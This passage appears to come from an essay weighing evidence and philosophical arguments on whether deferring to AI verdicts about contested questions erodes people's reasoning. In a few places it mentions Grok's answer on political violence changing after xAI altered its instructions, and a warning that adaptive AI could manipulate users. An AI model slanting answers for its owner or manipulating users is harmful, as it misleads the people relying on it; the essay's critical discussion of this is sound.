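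There is little evidence on lasting effects. Most tests took place straight after the lessons. Ellington found only four results on whether pupils retained operational skills when tested later without a calculator. They averaged −0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to +0.11, which is compatible with a moderate loss or a slight gain. There was too little data to say whether skills carried over to other subjects. All the test questions had right answers, so the results can show that a mental aid need not erode skill, but not how it affects reasoning about questions on which informed people disagree.

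### Satellite navigation and autopilots

Satellite navigation replaces more mental work than a calculator does. To cross an unfamiliar city without it, a person has to notice landmarks, remember turns and gradually build a mental map. A driver who follows spoken directions can skip nearly all of this, and no teacher makes them practise it.

In a 2020 study, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested how well 50 regular drivers found their way in virtual environments without directions. Those with more lifetime experience of GPS had worse spatial memory of the kind that depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain used in forming memories and mental maps. Over the next three years, this kind of memory declined most in those who used GPS most.

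However, the three-year result comes from only 13 people. With a sample that small, only correlations stronger than about 0.55, positive or negative, count as statistically significant. A measured correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere between 0.07 and 0.87. The study was also observational, and people who get lost easily may rely more on GPS, although Dahmani and Bohbot reported that feeling they had a poor sense of direction was not why heavy users had turned to it.

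Žnidarič and colleagues' review, which covered only harms, also links GPS navigation to weaker processing in the hippocampus. People who always follow directions probably get somewhat worse at finding their own way, but how much worse is uncertain.

This counts against the mental-aid view but doesn't refute it. The loss was in the skill that drivers handed over, and nothing in these results suggests that they became worse at unrelated tasks such as planning a budget. Many people would accept that trade. Drivers also find out whether the directions were right when they reach their destination or fail to.

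Pilots offer a closer comparison with AI verdicts, because their job is to supervise a machine and take over when it fails. Margondai and colleagues, summarizing 2014 work by Stephen Casner and others, report that cockpit automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but makes their minds wander more and weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next.

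### Search engines

Search engines made it easy to look up facts that people once had to remember. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on how this affects memory. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and later recalled fewer of them if they had believed the computer would save them than if they had believed it would erase them. In another, people who had just faced hard questions were slower to name the colour of computer-related words, which the researchers took as a sign that they were already thinking of looking up the answers.

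In 2018 a large replication project repeated the colour-naming experiment and did not get the original result. Reviewers now disagree about how much of the rest of the original work to believe. Margondai and colleagues write that parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate, and they mention it only as history. Žnidarič and colleagues call the "Google effect" well documented and cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Gong and Yang that connects habitual searching with poorer memory. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the failed replication undermines the idea that a hard question makes people think of computers but does not directly test whether people forget what they expect to be able to find again. Other research gives some support to the idea that they do.

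Forgetting trivia would not by itself make anyone a worse reasoner. It could sometimes matter, though, because a person needs to know some facts to notice that a verdict is odd. Someone who remembers roughly how many people die in political attacks each year is more likely to spot a figure that is ten times too high.

Nine experiments that Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported in 2015 bear more directly on reasoning. They tested whether people confuse what they can look up with what they know. Some participants searched the internet for explanations of things like how a zip works, while others had no internet access. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated matters, such as how tornadoes form. Those who had searched rated themselves higher. They also thought their brains would look more active on a scan.

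The searchers' high ratings matter in situations where people can't or don't look things up, such as an argument over dinner or a vote. A defender of the extended mind might still call the ratings accurate, since the searchers could look up tornadoes whenever they liked. But someone who thinks they already understand an issue has less reason to study it. The experiments support the claim that people fail to notice gaps in their understanding, but they measured confidence, not a loss of ability, and used questions about how things work, which have known answers.

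A search engine mostly returns pages, and the user has to choose among them, notice that they disagree and draw a conclusion, whereas an AI verdict arrives with that work already done. People don't necessarily learn less from a verdict, though. Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbots raised people's political knowledge about as much as search did.

### Colonoscopy

The most discussed evidence that AI itself causes deskilling comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at several centres that had begun using such a system routinely. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the system was introduced.

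The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. If the patients were otherwise alike, that would mean the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more of every thousand people they examined without AI.

Margondai and colleagues list criticisms that other doctors published soon after the study. The patients seen before and after may not have been comparable, because the groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study included only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the looking. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is stronger for adenomas per colonoscopy than for advanced growths, which are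 rare enough that a study of this size could easily miss a drop.

The study also had no control group of doctors who never got the AI. A randomised trial from 2023 found that AI of this type did not improve detection, which makes it less obvious why doctors would come to depend on it. The fall is a reason to run a proper removal test on doctors, but it is not yet good evidence that they lost skill.

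If the loss is real, the doctors would have had trouble noticing it. A missed adenoma usually goes unnoticed until much later, so a doctor who overlooks more of them can feel as competent as ever. People who judge contested questions often have the same difficulty. The comparison is limited, however, because spotting a growth on a screen is mostly a matter of perception, and laboratory tests can confirm it. Weighing two studies of immigration takes different abilities, and no laboratory test can confirm the conclusion.

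### Older people and technology

Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025) pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. We would expect the opposite if relying on technology steadily wore down people's minds. Of the two hypotheses Benge and Scullin contrast, their results favour "technological reserve", on which technology helps to protect the mind, over "digital dementia", on which technology weakens it.

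The result can't show that technology protected anyone. People in the early stages of decline often give up on devices they find confusing, so impairment may reduce technology use. Technology users may also be healthier, richer or better educated, and researchers can adjust only for differences they measured. Still, these data are hard to reconcile with a large, general harm. Even Žnidarič and colleagues cite broad reviews that found the overall effect of digital media on cognitive performance is often trivial.

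The study is only weak evidence about how people reason through contested questions. Cognitive impairment shows up as trouble with things like memory and everyday tasks, and a person can be free of it and still reason badly about politics. "Technology use" also includes activities that take mental effort, such as learning to use a new phone or writing emails to grandchildren. Asking a chatbot whether a news story is true may take much less.

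### What carries over to AI verdicts

The evidence is against the idea that mental aids damage thinking in general, but it does show that particular skills can suffer, most plausibly when people hand over a task before learning it or when nothing makes them keep practising. Whether AI verdicts are more like calculators or autopilots depends on how the aids differ.

One difference is reliability. Let *e* be the share of an aid's answers that are wrong, and *c* the share of those errors that the user catches. The share of all answers that are wrong and uncaught is then *e*(1 − *c*). Suppose heavy use lowers *c* from 50% to 20%. The figures below are invented.

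| Aid | Share of answers wrong | Errors accepted per 1,000 answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, including mistyped sums | 1% | 5 | 8 |
| AI verdicts on disputed facts | 15% | 75 | 120 |

The same loss of checking skill lets through 3 more errors with the calculator and 45 more with the AI. Losing the skill matters little if the aid almost never needs checking. Defenders of the mental-aid view can fairly reply that AI keeps improving, and that if its error rate on disputed facts fell to 1%, the two rows would be the same. But that error rate is hard to measure. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, whereas Wack and Warren found that Perplexity did not agree with roughly a fifth of Grok's verdicts of "true" or "false". For moral questions, there is no agreed error rate.

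The aids also differ in how much of the problem they take over. A calculator multiplies 48 by 21, but the pupil still has to realise that the problem calls for multiplication and work out what the answer means. The effort saved can go into the rest of the problem. *The extended hollowed mind* builds its argument on this difference. It accepts the comparison with older tools when people use AI to carry out a fixed procedure or retrieve a fact, which is often a sensible trade. It rejects the comparison for what it calls integrative reasoning, such as synthesis, argument and evaluation, because language models can do that work directly.

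Margondai and colleagues similarly argue that earlier tools stored information and did calculations but left people to put their thoughts together, while generative AI can do that too. They add that AI, unlike a calculator, adapts to its user. They draw on 2019 work by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, who warned that such systems could cause the abilities they extend to waste away and could be used to manipulate the user. Margondai and colleagues call the idea that AI breaks with the historical pattern a hypothesis with early and limited support, which seems fair given how little of the evidence comes from removal tests.

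Getting a verdict from AI doesn't have to reduce the total amount of reasoning a person does, because she can put the saved effort into another question. A mother who accepts an AI's verdict that a phone ban would help her son's school might go on to consider how the school should enforce it. But if she asks for a verdict on enforcement as well, she has no harder task left to put that effort into.

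Perhaps the most important difference is whether people need the skill they hand over in order to check the aid. A pupil who mistypes 48 × 21 as 480 × 21 gets 10,080, but she can tell this is wrong without long multiplication, because 50 × 20 is 1,000. Estimation is a separate and easier skill, and Hodgen and colleagues recommend teaching it so that pupils can check what a calculator displays. A driver can check directions against road signs.

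The overlap between checking an answer and working it out is much greater for AI verdicts on contested questions. To judge whether Grok was right about political violence, a user has to ask what counts as an attack, which researchers to trust and whether deaths are the right measure, which is most of the work of answering the question. It takes less effort to ask a second chatbot or see whether the answer gives a source, but a second chatbot may share the first one's mistakes, and a source helps only a reader who can judge it.

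The evidence on calculators suggests that it matters whether people learn a skill before they start using an aid for it. Adults who learned to weigh evidence before chatbots arrived may be like the older pupils, who kept their arithmetic skills while using calculators. A fifteen-year-old who has asked AI for verdicts from the start is more like the nine-year-olds in Grade 4. But the older pupils also had teachers who kept setting them sums, and few adults have anyone who makes them keep practising on contested questions.

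## The view that deferring to a more reliable source is good reasoning

A parent who lets a chatbot weigh the studies on school phone bans may lose some practice at weighing them, but some philosophers would say she can still have reasoned well. If the chatbot gets such questions right more often than she does, she is more likely to reach a true belief by adopting its conclusion than by working through the studies herself. On this view, part of reasoning well is knowing when to decide whom to trust instead of working out the answer oneself.

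People who hold this view can accept that skills fade. Their claim is about what a person should believe now, and it can be true even if she is worse at weighing studies next year. Most of their arguments are about human experts and predate chatbots.

### Hardwig on trusting experts

The philosopher John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) by noting that he believed many things without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

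Hardwig holds that a person can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for a claim. A patient may know nothing about heart rhythms but know that her doctor has trained for years and examined her. What she knows about the doctor adds nothing to the evidence about her heart, but it makes her belief in the diagnosis rational. He thinks this is true even if she couldn't carry out the doctor's inquiry, judge how good it was or understand its results. Otherwise, he argues, we would have to say that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members' beliefs become.

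Hardwig also argues that thinking for oneself can be irrational. A layperson may raise an objection that the expert hadn't thought of, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is good. The layperson may have to accept that it isn't, "even though it still seems good to him". Hardwig calls intellectual self-reliance a "romantic ideal", because anyone who practised it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) describes a similar tension between thinking for oneself and loving the truth, since the best available way to reach an answer is typically to rely on someone else's thinking.

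Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps 50 more, and one group then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If people could know something only by having the evidence for it themselves, none of the 99 would know the paper's result.

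Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer when the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is giving in to social pressure. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument. They also apply to Grok. A user who learns that xAI's instructions changed Grok's answer on political violence within weeks has a good reason to reject Grok's verdict on that subject, even if she knows nothing about it.

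Hardwig also requires that a chain of trust end with someone who has the evidence. A chatbot can be a link in such a chain if it passes on what researchers found. But Wack and Warren found that Grok usually names no source, and then a user can't easily tell whether the chain ends with researchers, a newspaper column or nobody.

### Preemption and the track record

A person who defers still has to decide what to do with her own reasons. Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, answers with the preemption thesis, on which an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". Suppose a patient blames last night's prawns for her stomach pain, and her doctor diagnoses an ulcer. According to the preemption thesis, she should no longer count the prawns as even a small reason for doubt, though she still remembers eating them. Thomas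 Grundmann holds a similar view about experts. In a passage that *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes and criticises, he writes that once we learn what an authority believes, our own reasoning on the matter "is to be bracketed".

Zagzebski gives two ways to justify treating someone as an authority. A person can judge, after careful thought, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Or she can judge that deferring is more likely to give her a belief that survives her own careful reflection. Because the person makes this judgement herself, Zagzebski sees deference as a use of autonomy. Zagzebski wanted to show that even the teaching authority of the Catholic Church could be justified this way, so she did not mean the thesis to apply only to settled questions.

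The main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski adapted from the philosopher Joseph Raz, rests on the authority's track record. Suppose Clara answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. Her source gets 90 right, and their errors are independent, meaning that neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is.

| | Source right | Source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clara right | 54 | 6 |
| Clara wrong | 36 | 4 |

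Clara and the source disagree on 42 questions, and the source is right on 36 of those, or about 86%. If Clara always defers, she gets 90 right. If she instead keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she gets the 54 on which both are right, 18 from the disagreements where she defers, and 3 from those where she doesn't. That makes 75, which is 15 fewer than if she always defers.

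Clara's score from deferring does not depend on her own skill. If years of deference reduced her accuracy to 50%, she would still get 90 right by deferring and would have even more reason to defer. The danger is that the source might get worse. If its accuracy also fell to 50%, Clara would get 50 right by deferring, where she once got 60 alone, and she would be less able to notice the change.

### Weighing all the evidence

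Defenders of the total evidence view think Clara should treat the source's answer as one strong reason among others. Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), holds that people should always weigh expert testimony together with the other relevant evidence they have. The calculation above assumed that Clara can't tell her good answers from her bad ones, but her evidence is stronger on some questions than on others. If she is a nurse, she may have only a vague impression of whether waiting times have risen nationally but have seen the records for her own hospital.

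Suppose Clara starts out thinking "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and a source that is right 90% of the time answers "yes". The odds are now 9 to 1 for "yes". If her own independent evidence favours "no" by 20 to 1, the combined odds are 20 to 9 for "no", and she should overrule the source. If her evidence favours "no" by only 5 to 1, the combined odds are 9 to 5 for "yes", and she should accept the source's answer with less confidence. She should overrule it only if her evidence favours "no" by more than 9 to 1, enough on its own to make her more than 90% sure.

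Suppose Clara faces 1,000 questions. On 900 of them her evidence is weak and she is right 56% of the time. On the other 100 it is strong and she is right 96% of the time. Her overall accuracy is still 60%. If she defers to the source on the 900 and uses her own judgment on the 100, she gets 810 + 96 = 906 right, six more than by always deferring.

| Clara's rule | Right answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|
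| Never defer | 600 |
| Keep her own answer in a random half of disagreements | 750 |
| Always defer | 900 |
| Follow herself only when 96% sure, and be right 96% of those times | 906 |
| Follow herself only when 96% sure, but be right 70% of those times | 880 |

The last row shows why preemptionists doubt that people should do this. If Clara feels 96% sure but is right only 70% of the time, she loses 20 correct answers by trusting herself, more than three times the number she could have gained. People often misjudge their own competence, as Fisher's search experiments suggested, and someone who has misread a study can feel as sure as someone who has read it correctly.

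Preemptionists can add that if Clara is right 96% of the time on the 100 questions, the source is not an authority for her on them. Both sides would then tell her to follow her own judgment on those questions and the source on the 900. They would still disagree about whether people can identify the 100, which researchers could test by asking people when they would overrule a source and scoring the results.

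Clara's own view can also be useful when it is too weak to change her answer. In the first example, she and the source agree on 58 questions and are right on 54, or 93%. So she should be 93% confident in the source's answer when they agree and 86% confident when they disagree. Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that preemption gives problematic results especially when a layperson and an authority already share a belief. The example suggests one such problem, since if Clara sets her reasons aside, she can't count the agreement as confirmation and stays at 90%. But adjusting her confidence based on whether they agree would improve her average Brier score only from 0.090 to 0.089.

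If Clara doesn't have to answer every question, she could also answer only when she and the source agree. She would then make 4 errors instead of 10, but she would leave 42 questions open, including 36 that the source got right.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

The track-record argument depends only on how often a source is right, so it seems to apply to AI. But philosophers usually define an authority as someone who knows or understands much more than a novice, and knowledge requires belief. If language models have no beliefs, they can't be authorities in this sense.

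The philosopher Rico Hauswald took up this problem in 2025. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald noticed that people's relationships with chatbots resemble novices' relationships with experts in several ways. He saw that he could deny that chatbots are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority, and he chose the third. On his account, a user defers to an AI by treating its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to adopt the conclusion they suggest. The outputs must in fact be reliably related to the truth, but the system need not believe anything.

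Even human experts may not need to believe what they say. Lackey imagines a very modest doctor whose doubts stop her from believing her own diagnoses and suggests she might still be an expert if what she tells patients is reliably true.

Bell (2026) objects in a master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, that Hauswald's definition of authority is too broad. A tree's rings would count as an authority on its age because they reliably indicate it. Bell is probably right that this stretches the word "authority". But a forester who trusts the rings over her own guess is reasoning well, whatever we call the rings, so the objection doesn't undermine the track-record argument. Bell prefers to treat AI systems as if they were human witnesses when deciding how far to trust them. A user choosing between two chatbots would then ask about their track records, their biases and whether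 other sources agree.

Mizrahi also objects that language models are "bullshit machines", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk produced without concern for the truth. This matters if it makes the outputs unreliable, but a system with no concern for the truth could still be right 90% of the time, so someone has to measure its accuracy. Another of Mizrahi's objections is that language models can't take responsibility for what they say. This doesn't change Clara's calculation, but it removes one reason to expect a source to stay reliable. A doctor, by contrast, can lose her licence for giving careless diagnoses.

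Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini take a middle position. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the Zurich biomedical ethics institute IBME, they argue that AI systems can't be experts but can have weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Benjamin Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities and asks how people should respond to them. He defines AI preemptionism as the view that when a user recognises an AI system as an authority in some domain, its output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. He finds the view attractive because such a system can be very accurate and doesn't get tired, but he thinks three standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI.

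One risk is uncritical deference. Authorities make mistakes, and they may lack information that a layperson has. For example, a patient might suspect that her doctor doesn't know about her new medicine. But Lange thinks that users of an AI with an impressive record may assume it has already taken everything they know into account.

The second problem is entrenchment, which Lackey raised about human authorities. Someone who grew up in a corrupt community may have learned to trust its leaders, and preemption requires her to set aside the doubts that could lead her to stop trusting them. Lange argues that AI makes entrenchment harder to escape because it can also shape what people see and doesn't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them about a human expert.

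The third is that people lose their own reasons for what they believe. A human expert can usually offer a layperson new reasons to replace the old ones, while an opaque system only returns an output. A doctor who accepts such a system's diagnosis and drops his own medical reasoning can no longer say what his belief is based on.

Lange presents no experiments on how users behave. His objections also fit some systems better than others, and many of his examples come from medical imaging and finance. A chatbot gives reasons if asked, although they may not be the reasons that produced its verdict. Grok also calls some claims mixed, which is a kind of hesitation. The loss of grounds is therefore most serious for users who read only the verdict.

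Lange's alternative is a version of the total evidence view, on which the AI's output joins the user's own reasons. In his rule, the user withholds deference, or reconsiders it, under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
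- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Under Lange's rule, the user defers if none of the listed conditions applies. This makes it look much like preemption with a list of exceptions. Hardwig, who favours strong deference, already allowed exceptions for biased and dishonest experts. Suppose no condition applies, but Clara has read the same studies as the AI and independently judges them to favour the opposite answer by 3 to 1. If she weighed all the evidence, her confidence in the AI's answer would fall from 90% to 75%. Lange says users should integrate the AI's output with their own reasons, but under his rule Clara would only defer.

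The rule also avoids the three objections only if users notice when a condition applies. Someone who assumes that the AI has considered everything will never think she has a reason it missed. Someone whose news feed hides the AI's bias won't find the evidence of it. Lange responds that to count as an authority, a system must be accurate over time, have a mechanism for ongoing reliability checks and give users a way to detect when they shouldn't trust it. He concludes that few current systems would easily qualify, though narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing. General chatbots, which people ask about politics, are much further from qualifying, and making them more accurate would not by itself give users a way to detect their errors.

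Lange argues that conditional deference would also protect human expertise, because experts would have to stay alert for signs of trouble. He offers no data on this, and in aviation, supervising automation did not keep pilots good at diagnosing its failures. A user who follows Lange's rule would practise judging sources but might rarely weigh conflicting studies.

### Deference without a track record

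Clara knew her source was right 90% of the time because someone had counted its correct answers. On a contested question, nobody can count correct answers in a way all sides accept.

Under Lange's rule, people usually should not defer on such questions, because when informed people disagree, there are often comparably reliable authorities on both sides. Hardwig similarly says that when experts are divided, a layperson should suspend belief or, if she can't, admit that she has chosen on a nonrational basis. She could follow the best experts if she could rank them, but the best experts sometimes disagree too. She can't expect to settle the matter herself, because her own casual inquiry is weaker than theirs. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also argues that the public is not equipped to judge between disagreeing experts. These arguments for deference therefore give little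 support to accepting an AI verdict on a contested question or to trusting one's own.

The arguments for deferring to a more reliable source support deferring to a chatbot on how expert opinion divides. "Most researchers who have studied this think the ban helped a little, and a minority think the schools were too different to compare" is a factual claim that someone can check. It also lets a layperson see whether there is an expert view to defer to, which the verdict "the ban helped" does not.

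A source's reliability on settled questions is only partial evidence of its reliability on contested ones, where it lacks a track record. Some of the same skills matter in both cases, and a system that misreads sample sizes in settled research will probably misread them in disputed research. But a system can do well on settled questions by repeating what reference works agree on, which doesn't help when they disagree. Owners also have more reason to slant answers about political violence than about the boiling point of water, so Grok could have scored the same on settled questions in May and July while its answer on political violence changed.

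If the source were right 90% of the time on settled questions but only 70% of the time on contested ones, Clara should overrule it on contested questions whenever her own odds against its answer exceeded 7 to 3, rather than 9 to 1. If its accuracy on those questions were 55% and hers were still 60%, she would do better alone. Her accuracy would probably fall too, so the source might still be more reliable than she is, but she can't tell from its record on settled questions.

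Questions that were contested and later resolved would be a better substitute. Researchers could ask an AI system how likely a new policy is to reduce attacks, wait for the results, and compare its Brier score with those of people who reasoned alone. But the disputes that get resolved may be easier than the rest.

Moral disagreements rarely resolve in this way. Zagzebski's second justification could still apply to them, because a person can ask whether she still holds a belief after reflecting on it, even without an agreed answer. Zagzebski thinks people can recognise wisdom, and names Socrates and the Buddha as examples, but she offers no formula for resolving disagreements. Reflecting on a chatbot's verdict with the same chatbot is also a poor test, since the person may still accept the verdict only because the chatbot keeps supplying arguments for it. A harder test would be to ask the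 person some weeks later, without the chatbot and after she has read the best case for the other side. Even a verdict that passed this test would not satisfy philosophers who think people should not take moral views on trust.

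## The view that contested questions call for one's own understanding

Some philosophers think that people who took a chatbot's verdicts on trust would be missing something even if it were always right. A voter could correctly believe that a tax is unfair without knowing why it is. On contested questions, these philosophers say, people should want understanding, which means grasping the reasons for a conclusion well enough to explain them and apply them to a new case.

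Immanuel Kant gave an early version of this view in his 1784 essay on enlightenment. He thought most people relied on others' guidance out of laziness or fear, when they could have used their own minds. His examples were a book that understands for me, a pastor who has a conscience for me and a doctor who chooses my diet, and his complaint applies even if the pastor gives good advice.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that". He made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side. In morals, religion and politics, he thought three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consisted of answering whatever seemed to favour its rivals, so someone who has only the conclusion lacks most of what would justify it.

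### Eleanor and the meat

Alison Hills made the modern case for this view in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In one of her examples, which Sliwa retells in *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realizes that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

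Suppose Eleanor asks a chatbot instead, gets the same verdict and gives up meat. Suppose also that the verdict is correct because of how much farmed animals suffer. Hills lists six things that a person who understands a moral truth can do in the right circumstances. The second column applies each to Eleanor.

| Ability | What Eleanor would be able to do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow an argument that chickens suffer too much to justify the pleasure of eating them |
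| Explain it in her own words | Give her brother that argument over dinner |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Hear how the chickens live and conclude that buying them is wrong |
| Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons | Hear how caged hens live and reach a view about eggs |
| Give the right reasons for the conclusion | Say that chicken is wrong because of the suffering, not because it is unhealthy |
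| Give the right reasons for a similar conclusion | Say why buying eggs from caged hens would be wrong |

The verdict "eating meat is wrong" gives Eleanor none of these abilities. If a restaurant offers her meat grown from cells in a tank, she has to ask again, because she doesn't know what the objection was and so can't tell whether it still applies.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, compares understanding to knowing how to swim. People usually can't acquire it by being told something and have to develop it through practice. She argues that it matters because it helps people judge new cases correctly and lets them do the right thing for the right reasons. Kant illustrated the second point with a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty rather than self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he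 isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

A reliable chatbot that was always available would weaken the first reason, since Eleanor could ask it about eggs, oysters and cultured meat in turn. It would not affect the second.

### Finding a moral expert

Sarah McGrath discussed pure moral deference in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). Pure moral deference means adopting someone's moral view because you think they have better moral judgement, not because they know more facts. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she said that nobody is surprised if a driver turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction. But it seems odd for a man who knows the facts about factory farming and thinks eating meat is fine to be a vegetarian because his wife says it's wrong.

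McGrath thinks such deference isn't wrong in principle and can give people moral knowledge. The difficulty is identifying an expert. Anyone can check a weather app by going outside, and someone with no sense of direction can still tell whose directions get her to the station. But the philosophers Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard hold different moral theories and reach different answers, and a layperson can't find out which of them is more reliable without using her own moral judgement. If her judgement is poor, she will tend to choose a poor expert.

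Eleanor has the same trouble with the chatbot. She can check its arithmetic, but she can't check its verdict on meat without thinking through the question herself.

Sliwa replies that if Eleanor can't confirm that the chatbot is right about meat, she can't confirm that her own view is right either. McGrath's point therefore gives Eleanor a reason to be less sure of any answer, but no reason to prefer her own. Hills agrees that worries about reliability can't explain why people feel they should make up their own minds.

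Another explanation, offered in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, is that moral deference looks suspicious because people are deferring to someone no better placed to judge than they are. In that case, the suspicion should fade if an AI became clearly better than people at moral questions, though Hills's objection would remain.

### The defence of moral testimony

Sliwa argues that taking someone's word on a moral question is no worse than taking it on any other. In one of her cases, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents to pay more. They ask a friend because they know they would like the answer to be yes. In another, Susan can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her, and she asks for advice because she is inclined to make excuses for them. Some people are also better at making certain moral distinctions,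 much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

Hills doesn't object to advice that people use to guide their own thinking. But Sliwa thinks that perhaps the couple should avoid thinking more, since it gives them a chance to talk themselves out of an unwelcome answer.

Sliwa also has an explanation for why other cases seem so strange. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he needs to ask, but given that he does, phoning is the best thing he can do. Someone who always asks her mother so that she can blame her later has a bad motive. Eleanor's mistake is to rely on one friend's word about eating meat, a question on which thoughtful people disagree. A friend who is reliable in general may not be reliable on this, and a different friend might have told her the opposite. Sliwa compares her to the owner of a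 supposed Monet, who can't settle whether it is authentic by picking one expert to believe when the experts disagree.

Sliwa's argument therefore gives little support to anyone defending AI verdicts on contested questions. She defends relying on a source when a person has good reason to think it is more reliable than they are, and she thinks controversy usually removes that reason, whether the question is moral or not. She and Hills would both advise Eleanor against giving up meat on a chatbot's word alone.

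Sliwa and Howell would disagree about a chatbot known to be reliable. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as dependably as a map gives directions. Sliwa's argument gives no reason to avoid such an app. She thinks that someone who consults a reliable source because she wants to do right is acting well, and that she takes a risk if she relies on her own weaker judgement instead. Testimony can also include reasons ("it's wrong because it's cruel"), so it can help people understand. Howell still thinks there is something wrong with people who simply defer to the app.

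Hills's position had softened by 2013. She accepted that some people should do as they are told, because their own judgement is too biased or undeveloped, and described trusting moral testimony as typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable. *Testimony and Moral Understanding*, a 2013 blog post, argues that testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and without people doing better to ignore it. That seems right to me in Eleanor's case, because if eating meat is wrong, it is better that she stops without knowing why than that she carries on while she thinks about it.

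### Partisan reasoning and the choice of whom to trust

When people think for themselves about politics, they often look for reasons to support what their own side already believes. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers read it more accurately. When the same numbers were presented as evidence on whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime, people read them more accurately if the correct answer suited their politics, and this gap was larger among those who were good with numbers. Later studies have not always found that numerical skill widens the gap, but the partisan bias itself is hard to dismiss.

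So a voter who asks an AI to read the table may end up with a more accurate belief than if she reads it herself. People who value understanding can accept this, because the table has a correct reading. Howell distinguishes several kinds of moral deference, and finds them more troubling as they move from facts to basic values. Eleanor might ask:

- whether chickens feel pain, which is a question of fact
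- what her own values imply about eating them, which leaves the values hers
- whether animal pain matters at all, which asks the chatbot to supply the value

Only the last two are troubling, and the last is the worst. Partisan bias is a good reason to ask for outside help with the facts, and also a reason to let someone else check how one applies one's values, as the wedding couple did. It is a much weaker reason to let someone else choose those values.

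Another reply is that choosing whom to trust is an exercise of autonomy. Howell agrees that a person can freely choose to defer and freely act on what she learns. He describes Gary, who distrusts his moral intuitions, doubts that studying ethics would improve them, and therefore does whatever the app tells him. It would be strange to call Gary unfree, since he has thought about his situation and is trying to do right.

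But choosing a source freely is only part of epistemic agency, which is a person's control over how they form, check and revise their beliefs. Gary chose how to form his beliefs, but he has much less control over revising them, because he will change his mind when the app's verdict changes and has no other grounds for doing so. When xAI changed Grok's instructions, a user who had freely chosen to trust Grok would have got a new view of political violence without deciding anything.

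Howell doubts, though, that understanding is quite what Gary lacks. He imagines Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and feels the right way about it, but can't explain herself or follow a sophisticated argument. She fails four of Hills's six tests for understanding and is still admirable. He also imagines Alastair, who can defend his moral views against anyone but is wrong because of a subtle mistake. Nobody can understand why something is true if it is false, so Alastair lacks understanding too, yet he doesn't have Gary's problem. Howell thinks the problem is that Gary's beliefs bypass his character. Gary might learn that he should give to the poor and feel no inclination to do it. Hills answers that a belief taken on trust might be a first step towards the feelings and motives that Howell wants.

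Alastair's case makes Hills's account hard to apply to contested questions. If two people defend opposite views on meat equally well, at most one of them understands, and nobody can show which. Researchers could still score how well each person reasons, but that would test something slightly weaker than understanding.

### What people presuppose when they ask

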